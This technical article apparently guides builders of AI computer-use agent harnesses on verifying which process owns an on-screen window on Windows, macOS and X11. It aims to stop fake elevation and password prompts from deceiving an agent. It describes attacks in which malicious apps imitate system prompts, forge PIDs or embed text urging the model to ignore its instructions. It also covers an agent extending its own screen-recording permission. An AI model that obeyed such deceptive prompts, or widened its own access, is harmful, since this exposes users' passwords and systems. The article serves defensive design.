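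Microsoft has also lowered its claims about the feature. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, gave the main priority as "a strong security boundary" between elevated and ordinary programs. The August 2026 release notes state that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary". When the feature is on, a harness can reasonably treat a high integrity level as stronger evidence of the user's approval, but not as proof.

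An ordinary harness may still be able to read an elevated program's integrity level with the feature on. One of Forshaw's bypasses relied on an ordinary program opening an elevated process and reading its token, and Microsoft's fix blocked a later step in the bypass. But this finding comes from a preview build and may not hold for the current release.

The same August update introduced a preview feature that may be more useful to harnesses. Authorised components can put an agent identifier in a process's token, and Windows protects the identifier and passes it to any child processes. Microsoft describes its use in sign-in requests. If harnesses can also read it, they could tell whether a window belongs to a program that the agent started, which they can't learn from an integrity level.

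### The secure desktop

Windows can keep several desktops in one user session, each with its own windows. Only one is displayed at a time, and it receives the mouse and keyboard input. The virtual desktops that people use to organise their work all belong to just one of these desktops.

By default, when Windows needs to ask the user about a program's request for elevation, it switches to the secure desktop and shows the prompt over a dimmed picture of the user's ordinary desktop. It switches back once the user has answered. Programs running as the user have no access to the secure desktop, even if the user is an administrator, so they can't open windows on it, capture it or send it clicks.

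An ordinary harness therefore cannot see or click the genuine prompt. Depending on the capture method, a screenshot taken while the prompt is open may fail, come out black or repeat an earlier image. Hit tests find only windows on the harness's own desktop.

The UIAccess flag lifts UIPI's restrictions between windows on one desktop, but it does not by itself give a program on the ordinary desktop access to the secure one. Microsoft's policy page notes that UIAccess programs can exchange information with elevation and logon prompts, but a harness on the ordinary desktop cannot click "Yes" on the secure desktop just because it has the flag.

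Under default settings, an elevation prompt that appears in an ordinary harness's screenshot is therefore not a real prompt waiting for an answer. It may be a picture in a help article or video, a web page's imitation, or a malicious application's window. The agent has no reason to click "Yes" or type a password into it. The same applies to imitations of the sign-in screen that asks for the user's Windows password, because the real one also appears on the secure desktop.

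The rule needs no PID, path or signature. A builder can include it in the model's instructions, but should also enforce it in the harness, because a deceptive prompt may come with text that persuades the model to ignore its instructions. To help the harness recognise an elevation prompt, the model can describe what it is about to click, and the harness can then refuse the action. An attacker may avoid detection by making the window look less like an elevation prompt, but this also makes the imitation less convincing.

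Many other legitimate requests for passwords and permissions appear on the ordinary desktop. Windows may ask there for the password to a shared network folder, and browsers and password managers show their own prompts. An attacker who knows the rule can imitate one of these, and the harness must then trace the window to its program instead.

A genuine elevation prompt also affects actions the harness has already queued. Suppose the model returns a click followed by typing, and the click starts an installer that requests elevation. If the harness carries on, the typing may fail or go to whatever window is active when the ordinary desktop returns. When the harness loses access to the display, it should discard the remaining actions, tell the user that Windows may be showing a prompt that needs an answer, and take a new screenshot once access returns.

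### Settings and setups that break the rule

The rule depends on Windows showing the prompt on the secure desktop and on the harness capturing the screen while running as an ordinary program in the same session. Several common setups change one or the other of these conditions.

| Arrangement | Where a genuine elevation prompt appears | What a prompt in the screenshot may be |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, ordinary harness in the same session | On the secure desktop, outside the screenshot | An imitation or a picture |
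| Secure desktop turned off | On the ordinary desktop | Genuine or an imitation |
| UIAccess programs allowed to bypass the secure desktop | Sometimes on the ordinary desktop | Genuine or an imitation |
| UAC turned off | Nowhere | An imitation or a picture |
| Screen capture by a system service | On the secure desktop, which the service may be able to capture | Genuine or an imitation |
| Harness outside a Remote Desktop session | In the remote desktop program's window | Genuine or an imitation |
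| Harness outside a virtual machine | On the virtual machine's display | Genuine or an imitation |

The simplest exception is a UAC setting that lets Windows show prompts without dimming the desktop. A user with administrator rights can select it in the control panel, and an organisation can turn off the secure desktop by policy. The harness can check for this when it starts by reading the registry value PromptOnSecureDesktop, which ordinary programs can read but not change.

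With the secure desktop off, the real elevation prompt belongs to consent.exe, a Windows program in the System32 folder that runs at system integrity. An ordinary harness can capture the prompt, but UIPI should still block the harness's clicks. The harness may also fail to identify the prompt's owner, as can happen with system services, and should then leave the prompt to the user. If the secure desktop is off and the harness has UIAccess, it could click the prompt, which would let a deceived agent approve its own elevation.

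A separate policy lets UIAccess programs turn off the secure desktop for elevation prompts. It is off by default and mainly meant for Remote Assistance, where a helper needs to see the prompt on another person's screen. Some other remote-support products install a service that runs as SYSTEM and can capture the secure desktop directly. The rule does not apply if a harness gets screenshots from such a product.

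With Remote Desktop, what a harness can see and click depends on where it runs. A harness that runs as an ordinary program inside the remote session is subject to the usual restrictions. If it runs on the local computer, it captures the remote desktop program's window, which shows the whole remote session, including the secure desktop. The harness clicks in that local window, and the remote computer treats the clicks as input from its user.

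Virtual machines work in much the same way. The software that runs a virtual machine provides its display, keyboard and mouse, and the Windows system inside treats them as hardware. An agent that works through these virtual devices can see and answer a genuine elevation prompt as a person could. Many agents run in virtual machines for safety, so builders need to know whether their harness takes screenshots from inside or outside the virtual machine. They can find out by triggering a real elevation prompt and looking at what the harness captures.

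A harness running outside the virtual machine could use a small program inside it to report whether the ordinary desktop is receiving input. If it is, and the secure desktop setting is enabled, a visible elevation prompt is fake. If it is not, the prompt may be genuine, but an ordinary program can also create its own desktop and switch to it.

A malicious application can trigger a genuine elevation prompt and wait for the agent to click "Yes". Forshaw points out that the details in the prompt, such as the program's name, do not necessarily match what happens after the user approves. He expects malware to keep getting administrator rights by pressing users to accept prompts, even if Microsoft blocks every way to get those rights without one. A harness that can reach the secure desktop should therefore send elevation prompts to a person, who should approve only those that result from a task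 they gave the agent.

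## Finding a window's owner on macOS

The macOS window server records which process created each window, and a program in the user's session can read that record without special permission. The harness does need permission to read a window's title or capture its image. The macOS signature check is stronger than the Windows one because it covers the code a process is running as well as the file on disk.

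### What the window server reports

The usual call is `CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo`, which returns an array with one entry for each matching window in the current user session (Apple, *CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo(_:_:)*). An empty array means no window matched. NULL means the caller is outside a graphical session or no window server is running, which can happen if the harness starts as a background service. When the call returns NULL, the harness should treat every owner as unknown.

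Apple's *Required Window List Keys* lists eight values that every entry in the window list has. An ownership check mainly uses the window's number, the owner's PID, the bounds (position and size) and the layer. The owner's name and the window's title are not among the eight, so either may be missing.

The layer keeps some kinds of window in front of others. Ordinary application windows are on layer 0, and the menu bar is on a higher layer. If the harness requests only the windows on screen, macOS lists them from front to back, according to a comment in WebRTC (2014), the open-source code that browsers use for video calls and screen sharing. The harness can go down the list and stop at the first window whose bounds contain the click.

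Suppose the model wants to click at (1024, 1484) in a screenshot from a high-resolution display. Window bounds use a coarser unit than screenshots, and on this display one unit is two pixels wide, so the harness looks for (512, 742). The list, with invented values, begins like this:

| Order | Owner PID | Layer | Left, top | Width × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 24 | 0, 0 | 1512 × 33 |
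| 2 | 8841 | 3 | 300, 500 | 500 × 320 |
| 3 | 612 | 0 | 80, 60 | 1300 × 880 |

The click point is inside the window of process 8841 and outside the menu bar, so the harness should check process 8841. WebRTC can skip every window that is not on layer 0, which makes sense when a user is choosing a window to share. A harness that copied this filter would skip process 8841's window and attribute the click to process 612. Programs choose the layers of their own windows, so a security check has to include windows on every layer.

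A window's bounds are only a rectangle, which doesn't show whether part of the window is transparent or whether it lets clicks through to the window below. If an unexpected program's window covers the click point, the harness should stop, even though the click might pass through it.

### ScreenCaptureKit and the Accessibility interface

Two other interfaces can lead from a window to a process, but both need the user's permission. macOS manages these permissions through TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control). A background process called tccd handles the requests, according to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024).

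| Interface | What it reports | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo | PID, bounds, layer and order, sometimes the owner's name and the title | None for the PID, bounds and layer; Screen Recording for titles |
| SCShareableContent | Windows with their titles, frames and layers, and the application that owns each | Screen Recording |
| Accessibility | The button, text field or other element at a point, and the PID of the process that supplies it | Accessibility |

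SCShareableContent is part of ScreenCaptureKit, Apple's newer screen-capture framework. It can list all the windows an app may capture, or only those in front of or behind a given window (Apple, *SCShareableContent*). Each window has an owning application, and Apple's *SCRunningApplication* provides that application's PID, name and bundle identifier. The bundle identifier is a string, such as com.apple.Safari, that the developer puts in the application's package. Another developer can copy it, so the harness still has to check the application's signature.

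A harness that takes screenshots already needs Screen Recording permission, so it can use SCShareableContent without requesting another. The older window list has a security advantage because a program can read its PIDs without any permission. A builder can therefore run the ownership check in a small separate process that can neither capture the screen nor control the mouse.

The harness can use the Accessibility interface to request the element at a point and then that element's PID. This requires the Accessibility permission, which also allows the harness to operate other programs. *macOS 27 Golden Gate* (2026) reports that a developer with this permission read the position of another application's window on the first macOS 27 beta, moved the window by one pixel and put it back.

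The Accessibility API can report a different process from the window list for legitimate reasons. For example, when an application shows an Open or Save panel, a system service can draw the file list inside the application's window. The window list then gives the application as the owner, while an element in the panel can belong to the service. This resembles the packaged apps on Windows whose frame and contents belong to different processes. The harness should check both processes and, as with any accessibility data, ignore the element's label.

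### How access to window information has changed

Before macOS 10.15, released in 2019, any application could read the titles of other applications' windows. *Advances in macOS Security* (Jacobson and Yancey, 2019) explains that 10.15 requires Screen Recording permission to read titles because some contain account names or web addresses. Any application could still read the owner's name and PID without that permission. The call never displays a permission prompt and omits whatever the caller isn't permitted to see.

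Jacobson and Yancey's list of withheld values also included the sharing state, which controls whether other programs may read a window's contents. Apple's reference now lists it as guaranteed. A harness should therefore handle a missing value safely even when the documentation lists it as guaranteed.

Developers soon used the missing titles to check for screen-recording permission. On macOS 10.15, Chromium (2020) treated screen recording as permitted if it could read the title of at least one ordinary or Dock window from another process. From macOS 11, it used CGPreflightScreenCaptureAccess, which returns the permission's state without prompting the user.

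Owner names caused the same confusion years later. In *CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo returns kCGWindowOwnerName for other apps without Screen Recording permission*, a developer reported that macOS 26 withheld other applications' names from an app without Screen Recording permission, but the fourth beta of macOS 27 returned them to the same code. The developer asked whether this was a fault. An Apple engineer replied that the documentation describes no such restriction, so the values available without permission "may change at any time."

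Apple released macOS 27 on September 14, 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS 27 Golden Gate*. The beta result does not show whether the released version withholds owner names, so a builder who wants to log them should test the exact version in use. The ownership check needs only the PID, which Apple lists as guaranteed.

Developers on Apple's *ScreenCaptureKit* forum report other changes in the released macOS 27. They say an app without permission can still find the desktop background's window in the window list, but an older function that used to return a picture of that window now returns plain grey. Calling SCShareableContent instead brings up a warning that the app wants to record the screen and audio. On the second beta of macOS 27.3, a developer found that requesting Screen Recording permission neither displayed a prompt nor added the app to the list in System Settings, so the user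 had to find the list and add the app by hand. It isn't clear whether Apple intended this.

Permission can also lapse during a task. Since macOS 15, the system has asked users to renew some apps' screen recording access once a month (MacRumors, *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly*, 2024). An agent that sees this prompt about its own harness should leave it to the user, since clicking the button to allow another month would extend the agent's own access.

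Remote-support products may need to handle another permission. In *Public API to silently query "Remote Desktop" TCC authorization status*, a developer testing the fourth macOS 27 beta described a "Remote Desktop" entry in System Settings that was separate from Screen Recording. Granting it did not change the result of CGPreflightScreenCaptureAccess. The developer could detect it only through SCShareableContent, which displayed an alert every time. An Apple engineer knew of no function that reports its state.

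A harness also can't look up these permissions in TCC's database. According to Apple's release notes for the macOS 27 beta, quoted in *macOS 27 Golden Gate Announced* (2026), apps can no longer access the local database directly.

### From PID to code signature

The owner's name is weak evidence on macOS too. Apple defines *kCGWindowOwnerName* only as the name of the application that owns the window, so a malicious application can have the same name as SecurityAgent, the macOS program that asks for passwords.

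WebRTC leaves the red recording indicator out of its window list by checking for a window with the title "StatusIndicator" and the owner name "Window Server". If another program copied both strings, WebRTC would only omit an extra window from the list, but a harness that relied on the same strings could approve a click on a hostile window.

For a person investigating a strange window, pe-web.pages.dev's *How to find which process owns a window macOS* suggests finding the executable's path with the ps command and then inspecting its signature. A harness should instead check the running process, for two reasons. Someone may have replaced the file since the process started, and the PID may have passed to another process between the two commands. The check has five steps:

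1. The harness reads the window list and notes the window's number and its owner's PID.
2. It requests the process's audit token from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The token contains the PID and a version number, which changes when another process receives that PID or when the process switches to a different program.
3. It passes the token to the function SecCodeCopyGuestWithAttributes, which returns a reference to the running code.
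4. It passes that reference to SecCodeCheckValidity, together with a code requirement, a short rule about who must have signed the program and under what identifier. A result of zero means that the signature is valid and the program meets the requirement.
5. It reads the window list and the audit token again. The window number, PID and token should all be the same as before.

Suppose process 4312 opens a fake password prompt and exits just after step 1, and a genuine Apple program then starts with the same PID. Steps 2 to 4 would succeed because they would examine the Apple program. Step 5 would catch the change because the fake prompt closed when its process exited. If another process took over the PID after step 2, the audit token would no longer match and the lookup in step 3 would fail.

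macOS may refuse to provide the token for a process that runs under another account, as some authentication programs do. The harness can then look up the code by PID and repeat the window check, but this leaves a small opening for PID reuse, so it should treat the result as weaker.

Most mistakes are likely to be in the requirement. These examples look similar but accept very different programs:

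| Code requirement | Programs that meet it |
|---|---|
| `identifier "com.apple.Safari"` | Any program whose signer chose that identifier |
| `anchor apple generic` | Any program signed with a certificate that Apple issued, including those of outside developers |
| `anchor apple` | Any program that Apple signed as its own |
| `anchor apple and identifier "com.apple.Safari"` | Safari |
| `anchor apple generic and identifier "com.example.vault" and certificate leaf[subject.OU] = "A1B2C3D4E5"` | One program from one development team (both invented) |

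The last two name a specific program. `anchor apple` alone isn't strict enough for a system dialog, because it would also accept Apple-signed tools that display text supplied by another program.

As on Windows, a valid signature alone proves little. In 2019 Jacobson and Yancey announced that a future macOS would not run unsigned code by default, and Macs with Apple processors now do not run unsigned native programs. But a developer can meet this requirement with an ad hoc signature, which lets macOS detect changes to the program but does not identify its publisher.

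### Whether the program is running its own code

Injected code can defeat a signature check on Windows. macOS makes injection harder in one of two ways, depending on who made the program.

System Integrity Protection covers Apple's own software. *Unlimited ways to bypass your macOS privacy mechanisms* (Fitzl and Wojciech, 2024) describes it as restricting access to many system directories and preventing debuggers from attaching to processes that Apple signed directly. A debugger can read and change a running program, so it would otherwise be an easy way to take one over. The restrictions apply even to root, the administrator account. If the window owner is a genuine Apple program, the harness can therefore reasonably assume that it is running Apple's code. An administrator can turn the protection off from the Mac's recovery system, so the harness should check that it is on at startup.

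Other developers can opt in to the hardened runtime when they sign a program. By default, it stops debuggers from attaching and makes the program ignore settings that would load extra code at launch. It also limits the program to libraries signed by Apple or by the program's own development team. Many current applications use it because Apple requires it for notarization, Apple's automated scan of software before distribution. Jacobson and Yancey explained that software signed or built after June 1, 2019 would need notarization to pass Gatekeeper, the system that checks downloaded software.

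Developers can switch off individual protections with entitlements, which are permissions in the signature. An application that supports third-party plug-ins, for example, may allow libraries from any developer. Its signature remains valid, but hostile code could be running inside it. The harness can read the hardened runtime flag and the entitlements from the running code. It should treat a password manager's signature as weaker evidence if the application accepts outside libraries.

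Neither protection covers scripts or web pages. If a signed interpreter runs a hostile script, every part of the interpreter is still genuine.

### The processes behind genuine prompts

Several system processes display prompts, and some rely on another process to draw the window. The following names give a builder somewhere to start.

| Prompt | Process or system that requests it | Window owner to test for |
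|---|---|---|
| Password for an administrative action | authd | SecurityAgent |
| Touch ID or password to confirm the user's identity | coreauthd | coreauthd or one of its helpers |
| Permission to use private data or devices | tccd | UserNotificationCenter, on earlier versions |
| First launch of a downloaded application | Gatekeeper | CoreServicesUIAgent, on earlier versions |

SecurityAgent has the clearest documentation. According to Apple's *Authorization Services*, a background security server uses it whenever the user has to authenticate, so the application that needs authorisation never receives the password. An application that uses this system does not need to ask for the Mac password in its own window, and an agent should not type the password into such a window.

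A developer traced the process on macOS 26.5 in *SecurityAgent stealing keyboard focus on macOS 26 Tahoe*. Every 15 minutes, a company's device-management software ran a command that needed authorisation. This activated authd and then SecurityAgent, which connected to the window server, brought itself to the front and closed within 3 to 15 seconds. *SecurityAgent taking focus for plugin in macOS 26.1* describes SecurityAgent taking keyboard focus with no visible window. An agent that is typing at that moment may lose part of its text, so the harness needs to check which program will receive the keystrokes as well as what is under the mouse.

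SecurityAgent's location has changed. An older Apple source file, *src/authhost.cpp*, places SecurityAgent.app in the CoreServices folder, while a macOS 26 user complains about SecurityAgent.bundle. A check for a fixed path will fail after such a move, but one that uses a code requirement should still work.

A genuine authentication window may contain text from another company, because organisations can install plug-ins that add their own steps to a login. A developer of one such plug-in reports on Apple's *Security Interface* forum that each round of login on macOS 26 runs in a new SecurityAgentHelper process, which can display the plug-in's own view. The PID therefore changes with each round, and Apple's signature on the process does not mean that Apple wrote the request.

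The manual page quoted in How-To Geek's *What Is coreauthd and Why Is It Running on My Mac* describes coreauthd as a system process that "presents the authentication user interface." Applications use it to confirm the user's identity, for example before a password manager opens its password store.

tccd initiates privacy prompts, but it runs in the background and has another process draw the window. The application named in the prompt is separate from the window's owner. wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* explains that, before Apple fixed CVE-2025-31250, an app could make a genuine prompt name one program but give the permission to another.

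Prompts also differ in what they can grant. Jacobson and Yancey showed that a request to read the user's documents pauses the app until the user allows or refuses access. The first request for screen recording only sends the user to the system's settings. Those settings are in a genuine Apple window, so an ownership check would not stop the agent from giving a malicious application access to the screen. The harness should leave privacy settings to the user unless changing them is the task.

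Gatekeeper's prompt appears when someone first opens an application that a browser or another program has marked as downloaded. It can show where the file came from. The prompt is a genuine system dialog even when the application it would launch is malicious, so the agent cannot decide whether to click "Open" by identifying the window's owner.

All these prompts normally open on the user's ordinary desktop. macOS has no equivalent of the Windows secure desktop for them, so seeing a password prompt in a screenshot is not evidence that it is fake. The harness has to trace the prompt's owner to judge whether it is genuine.

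A genuine prompt should normally appear in both the window list and a full-screen capture, but it may be missing from the capture if the program set its window's sharing type to "none". That setting was meant to keep a window's contents out of other programs' captures. A developer who tested macOS 26.3.1 reported on Apple's forum that it no longer seemed to hide windows from ScreenCaptureKit on macOS 15 and later. Whether a prompt appears in a capture may therefore depend on the macOS version and the capture method.

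OpenClaw's *macOS permissions*, the documentation for an AI agent program, warns that macOS can restrict capture of the login screen, so a screenshot of only wallpaper does not show that the Mac is unlocked. A missing Screen Recording permission can produce a similar image. *Issue*, a post about macOS 26.1, describes a developer's program that captured only the desktop background until the user granted the permission. The harness should check the permission and the lock state before it lets a model act on an apparently empty desktop.

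Builders can settle most of this by triggering each prompt on a clean test Mac with the same version of macOS, taking a screenshot, and recording the window's layer and its owner's signing identifier. They should repeat the test after every major update, because an update that changes a prompt's owner would otherwise make the harness reject genuine prompts.

### How macOS identifies the harness

macOS also has to identify the harness before it allows the harness to capture the screen or click. OpenClaw's documentation explains that TCC ties a permission to an application's code signature, bundle identifier and location on disk. If any of these changes, macOS may treat the harness as a new application and drop the permission. Ad hoc signatures cause the same problem because they create a new identity with each build.

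TCC also uses code requirements, and macOS can deny an app permission when TCC cannot check them. On macOS 26.6.2, a developer on Apple's forum found that tccd had reached its limit on open files, with 250 references to the same app. Because tccd could no longer open the app to check its signature, macOS treated the app as denied and asked the user for permission again. Later checks allowed the same running app.

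Frequent screenshots add to this work. The maintainer of AltTab, a window switcher, counted 1,350 permission checks for 446 screenshots, or about three each. This count does not prove that the screenshots caused the fault, but a harness that captures the screen constantly should be designed to handle occasional failed checks. It should record "could not check" separately from "wrong program", and stop in both cases.

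OpenClaw checks separately for the Accessibility permission, which allows it to send clicks and keystrokes, and the Screen Recording permission, because an agent can have one without the other. For example, it may be able to see a button but not press it. System Settings can also show Accessibility as enabled when the permission belongs to an older build.

A macOS privacy permission sometimes names a different program from the one that made the request. The Eclectic Light Company's *Watching Mojave's privacy protection at work* (2018) found in system logs that TCC builds an "attribution chain" for the requesting process. On macOS 26.1, when a plain executable was launched from Terminal or the editor VS Code, System Settings listed Terminal or VS Code instead of the executable. An Apple engineer considered it a bug that plain executables were missing from the list. The same thing happens with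 AI tools. Staff at Cursor, an AI code editor, confirmed in *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"* that helper programs started by the editor trigger privacy prompts when they try to control other applications, but the prompt in the title names the editor.

A harness started from Terminal may therefore depend on a permission that belongs to Terminal. Other programs the user runs there may be able to use that permission too, including ones unrelated to the agent.

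Shared interpreters create a similar risk. Many agent tools are written in JavaScript and run on Node, whose executable is called node. When such a tool requests Accessibility permission, macOS may identify it only as node. If the user grants permission, any JavaScript package that runs through the same executable may also be able to control the desktop, according to OpenClaw. A malicious package could then click a button itself instead of deceiving the agent into clicking it.

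OpenClaw recommends removing node from the Accessibility list and giving the permission to a signed application with its own bundle identifier. The builder should also keep that application's scripts where other programs cannot change them, and should not let it run arbitrary code on request. Otherwise any program that could supply a script could still use the permission, even though System Settings would show a more specific name.

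## Finding a window's owner under X11

X11 is the older of the two systems that display windows on Linux. By default, an X server lets each client read and control the others' windows. A harness can therefore look up the owner of any window without special permission, but a malicious application has the same access.

### What clients can do to each other

A client usually connects by presenting a secret from a file in the user's home directory. The server then treats all clients almost identically. The harness can list every window, copy the screen, and send clicks and keystrokes through a testing extension. It can also move or cover another client's window, or change its title.

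Slides on keithp.com, the site of the X developer Keith Packard, list what a hostile client can do with this access. It can watch or fake input, imitate another program's output, capture the screen, and read or replace what the user has copied. Some ordinary desktop software needs the same powers. A compositor, for example, captures other windows, as the commenter mgraesslin pointed out in a reply to drago01 (2014), in *An extensive set of X.org vulnerabilities*. Packard's slides suggest turning off the testing extensions by default, but warn that doing so would break accessibility software. It would also disable any harness that uses them to click.

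This access limits what an ownership check can protect. Even if the check correctly identifies a genuine prompt and the agent types the user's password into it, a malicious application on the same server may be able to record the keystrokes. Password prompts often try to prevent this by grabbing the keyboard, which makes the server send key events only to them. But Daniel Richard G. (2013) reported in *XQueryKeymap() bypasses security-sensitive keyboard grabs* that another client can still query the server to find out which keys are down. An X.Org developer closed the report, saying the project would never have time to implement a fix.

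A harness should therefore avoid typing stored passwords on an X server it shares with untrusted programs, even when it has identified the prompt correctly. A malicious application can also answer the harness's own confirmation prompts, as it can on Windows when both run at the same integrity level.

### The PID a client reports about itself

X11 clients can attach named pieces of data, called properties, to windows. One of these, `_NET_WM_PID`, is meant to identify the process that owns the window. Clients don't have to set it, but if they do, *Application Window Properties*, part of the specification for Linux window managers, requires it to contain the PID of the client that owns the window. The window manager can use that PID to kill a program that has stopped responding.

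The server does not normally check the number. A client can write any PID it likes, and other clients can overwrite it later.

The property is also often missing or wrong without any intent to deceive. *RFC* (Caputo, 2019), a proposal to the X developers' mailing list, describes small programs, such as the document viewer xpdf, that never set it. Caputo also ran Firefox in a container with its own PID numbering. Firefox reported its PID within the container, but the window manager looked up that number on the host and found either nothing or an unrelated group of processes.

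Flatpak, a common way to install sandboxed Linux applications, causes the same problem. The bug report *xwayland pid flatpak always wrong* says tools that read a window's PID always got 0 or 2 for Flatpak windows. On the host, PID 2 normally belongs to part of the Linux kernel, which doesn't open windows.

X11 programs can run on one computer and display their windows on another. Hasselmann (2001), in *Re: NET_WM_PID is broken*, gave the example of a remote program with PID 4311, displayed on a computer where 4311 is the session manager. If the remote program froze, the window manager could kill the user's session manager instead. Under the current specification, window managers should also check the program's machine name, but the program supplies both the name and the PID.

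### Asking the server for the PID

The X server has better information because it holds the other end of each client's connection. *The X Resource Extension Version 1.2* (Ylimäki) specifies the XResQueryClientIds request, which makes this information available.

The X server gives each client a block of ID numbers for its windows and other resources, and rejects a new window whose ID is outside its creator's block. The first part of a window's ID therefore identifies the client. For example, a server might use the mask 0x001fffff to mark the bits that a client can choose. Setting those bits to zero in the window ID 0x04c00007 gives 0x04c00000, the start of the client's block.

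The harness sends the window's ID and requests the PID. The server finds the window's client and returns the PID that the kernel recorded for that client's local connection. The client doesn't supply this PID, so writing a false property has no effect on it.

Suppose a malicious application, process 4312, opens a fake password prompt. It sets `_NET_WM_PID` to 2210, the PID of the desktop's real authentication program. The two methods then lead to different programs:

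| | Reading `_NET_WM_PID` | Calling XResQueryClientIds |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the PID | The malicious application | The connection to the X server |
| PID | 2210 | 4312 |
| Executable, found through Linux's /proc directory | The real authentication program | A file in the downloads folder |
| Result | The agent types the password into the fake prompt | The harness stops the agent |

A harness could also compare the two numbers, but a mismatch alone is weak evidence of deception because a legitimate Flatpak application can also produce one.

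Most window managers put each application's window inside a frame that they own, which holds the title bar. If the harness queries the frame, the server correctly returns the window manager's PID rather than the application's. The harness should instead start at the root window, which contains all the others, find the child at the click point, and repeat the search within that child until it reaches the innermost window. If the windows inside the frame belong to different clients, the harness should check each of them.

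The window manager's list of windows is not a safe substitute for this search. Clients can mark a window, such as a menu or tooltip, so that the window manager does not manage it, and such windows are normally missing from the list. A malicious application can mark a fake prompt the same way.

If the server cannot identify a client, it leaves that client out of the reply without returning an error. A harness that asks about five windows may get four answers, so it has to match them by window ID, not by position. Ylimäki's specification is also inconsistent about the length field, which it defines in units of four bytes but gives as 4, rather than 1, for a four-byte PID. A builder should use an existing X11 library and test the result before relying on it.

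### Why desktops switched

Desktop developers adopted the server's answer mainly because the property was unreliable, not because they feared forged PIDs. GNOME's window manager, mutter, added a function for it in 2016 to match windows to Flatpak applications "without relying on the application" (Müllner, 2016, *Add meta_window_get_client_pid() method*). The reviewer noted that the X server had supported the request for about six years.

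Xfce's window manager, xfwm4, uses PIDs to kill programs that have stopped responding. Fourdan's change to xfwm4, *client*, made it prefer the PID reported by the X server, because a sandboxed program sets the window's PID property to the number it sees inside the sandbox. Outside the sandbox, that number may belong to an unrelated process, which xfwm4 could then kill.

KDE's task manager uses PIDs to match windows to applications and to show which ones are playing sound. KDE's *[platforms/xcb] Use XRES extension to get real window PID* changed that lookup to get the PID from the X server, but left the old property readable through another interface. A developer who uses KDE's libraries therefore has to check which of the two PIDs a function returns.

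Fourdan's *dix* proposes a change to the X server that would replace the PID a client writes to the property with the correct one. Older tools would then get the right PID without any changes. A harness's server may not have this change, and the harness doesn't need it when it can request the PID directly.

### Limits of the server's answer

The server identifies the process that opened a connection, which may not be the program that produced the window's contents.

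If a program connects directly from another computer, the server has no local PID for it. The server also doesn't send PIDs to remote clients, so the harness must be a local client. If either the program or the harness is remote, the reply contains no PID, and the harness should treat the owner as unknown.

A proxy can be more misleading because it produces a valid answer. When a user displays a remote program through SSH, the local SSH process connects to the X server. The harness finds a genuine SSH executable from the Linux distribution, even though a program on another computer drew the window. SSH should therefore not be on a list of programs allowed to ask for passwords in a window.

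Xwayland is the X server that runs X11 applications inside a Wayland session. It can give the PID of each X11 application, but the Wayland compositor's client is Xwayland itself. Xwayland has no record of native Wayland windows, so if one of them covers an X11 window, a harness that searches only through X11 may return the owner of the window underneath.

The server reports the PID from its own PID namespace, so a harness in another container may look up that number and find a different process. The kernel records the PID when the connection opens and does not update it if the process later runs a different program or shares the connection with another process. A hostile program could exploit this to make its window appear to belong to a trusted executable. The PID from the server is much harder to fake than the property, but it is weaker evidence than the macOS check of a running program's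 signature.

Even if the agent identifies the owner correctly, another client may have changed what the agent sees, because X11 allows clients to draw in each other's windows. For example, if the user's authentication program asks for permission to remove a firewall, a malicious application could paint over the text so that the prompt appears to request a spreadsheet update. The window, PID and executable would still belong to the authentication program.

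Input is no more reliable. An agent might find a command already typed in a genuine terminal and only need to press Enter, but another client could have typed it. A harness can reduce this risk by having the agent clear the line and retype the command, though another client could still add keystrokes.

### Attempts to isolate X11 clients

Developers have tried several times to separate X11 clients, so the lack of isolation is partly due to how people run the server. In *X11 security*, dec05eba (2021) changed a few lines of the X server so that a keylogger received only the keys typed into its own window. Window managers and other chosen programs kept wider access, and existing clients needed no changes. The demonstration addressed only keylogging, one of the problems on Packard's list.

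The SECURITY extension is the oldest of the general remedies. It divides clients into trusted and untrusted, and stops untrusted clients from interacting with trusted ones or recording what the user types into them. But untrusted clients can still spy on each other, so a browser and a sandboxed application that are both untrusted have no protection from one another. According to OSnews, every X.Org installation includes the extension, but no one has done meaningful work on it for a long time. The person who asked for keyboard protection in the 2013 bug report had never heard of it. SSH can use the extension for windows from remote machines, but desktop sessions normally treat local programs as trusted.

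A later project made finer rules possible. The *XACE Spec* (2009) describes its hooks, points in the server's code where an extension can allow or refuse an operation. Their first version generalised the SECURITY extension's checks. Another component must supply the rules, and mainstream desktops rarely use one for X11 clients.

Nested servers can separate groups of programs without changing how the main server works. One example is Xnest, which the package description *xlibre-server-xnest* describes as a client of the real X server and a server to its own clients. Programs inside it interact only with the nested server unless they can also connect to the real one. On the real server, Xnest appears to own everything inside it, so a harness there has to query the nested server to tell those programs apart. Developers use nested servers for testing, and some sandboxes use them for isolation.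 Qubes OS goes further by putting groups of programs in separate virtual machines, each with its own X server.

The most recent attempt comes from XLibre, a fork of the X.Org server. *RFC* (Weigelt, 2025), by XLibre's developer, describes a way to put clients into separate namespaces. Each namespace has its own clipboard data and invisible root window, but clients in the "root" namespace can still see everything.

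When the SECURITY extension refuses a request, some programs crash because they don't expect a refusal. Weigelt wanted to avoid this, so the new extension tries to imitate a normal result instead. Coopersmith (2025), an Oracle engineer replying in *RFC*, compared this to Trusted Solaris, an older high-security system that returned false success messages for the same reason.

According to the documentation for the *Xnamespace extension v1.0*, the XLibre server enables namespaces only when it is started with a namespace configuration file. The server assigns each client to a namespace by the authentication token it presents. A builder could put the harness in the root namespace and all other programs in restricted ones. This would work only if the other programs could not read the harness's token, so they would also need separate user accounts or a file sandbox. XLibre is available in some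 distributions' package collections, but the major desktops do not depend on it.

The practical way to isolate most agents is to run each in a separate virtual machine or container with its own X server and as few other programs as possible. A malicious application outside then cannot connect to the agent's display, but one that the agent installs inside still can.

### The retirement of X11 sessions

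The two largest Linux desktops had dropped their X11 sessions by late 2026. GNOME 49 disabled its X11 session by default, and Ubuntu 25.10 removed the option to run GNOME on X11. GNOME 50 came out in March 2026, and a commenter under LWN's announcement (2026) confirmed that it had no X11 session. It's FOSS's *GNOME 50 is Here, and X11 is Finally Gone* adds that GNOME's login screen can still start other desktops' X11 sessions.

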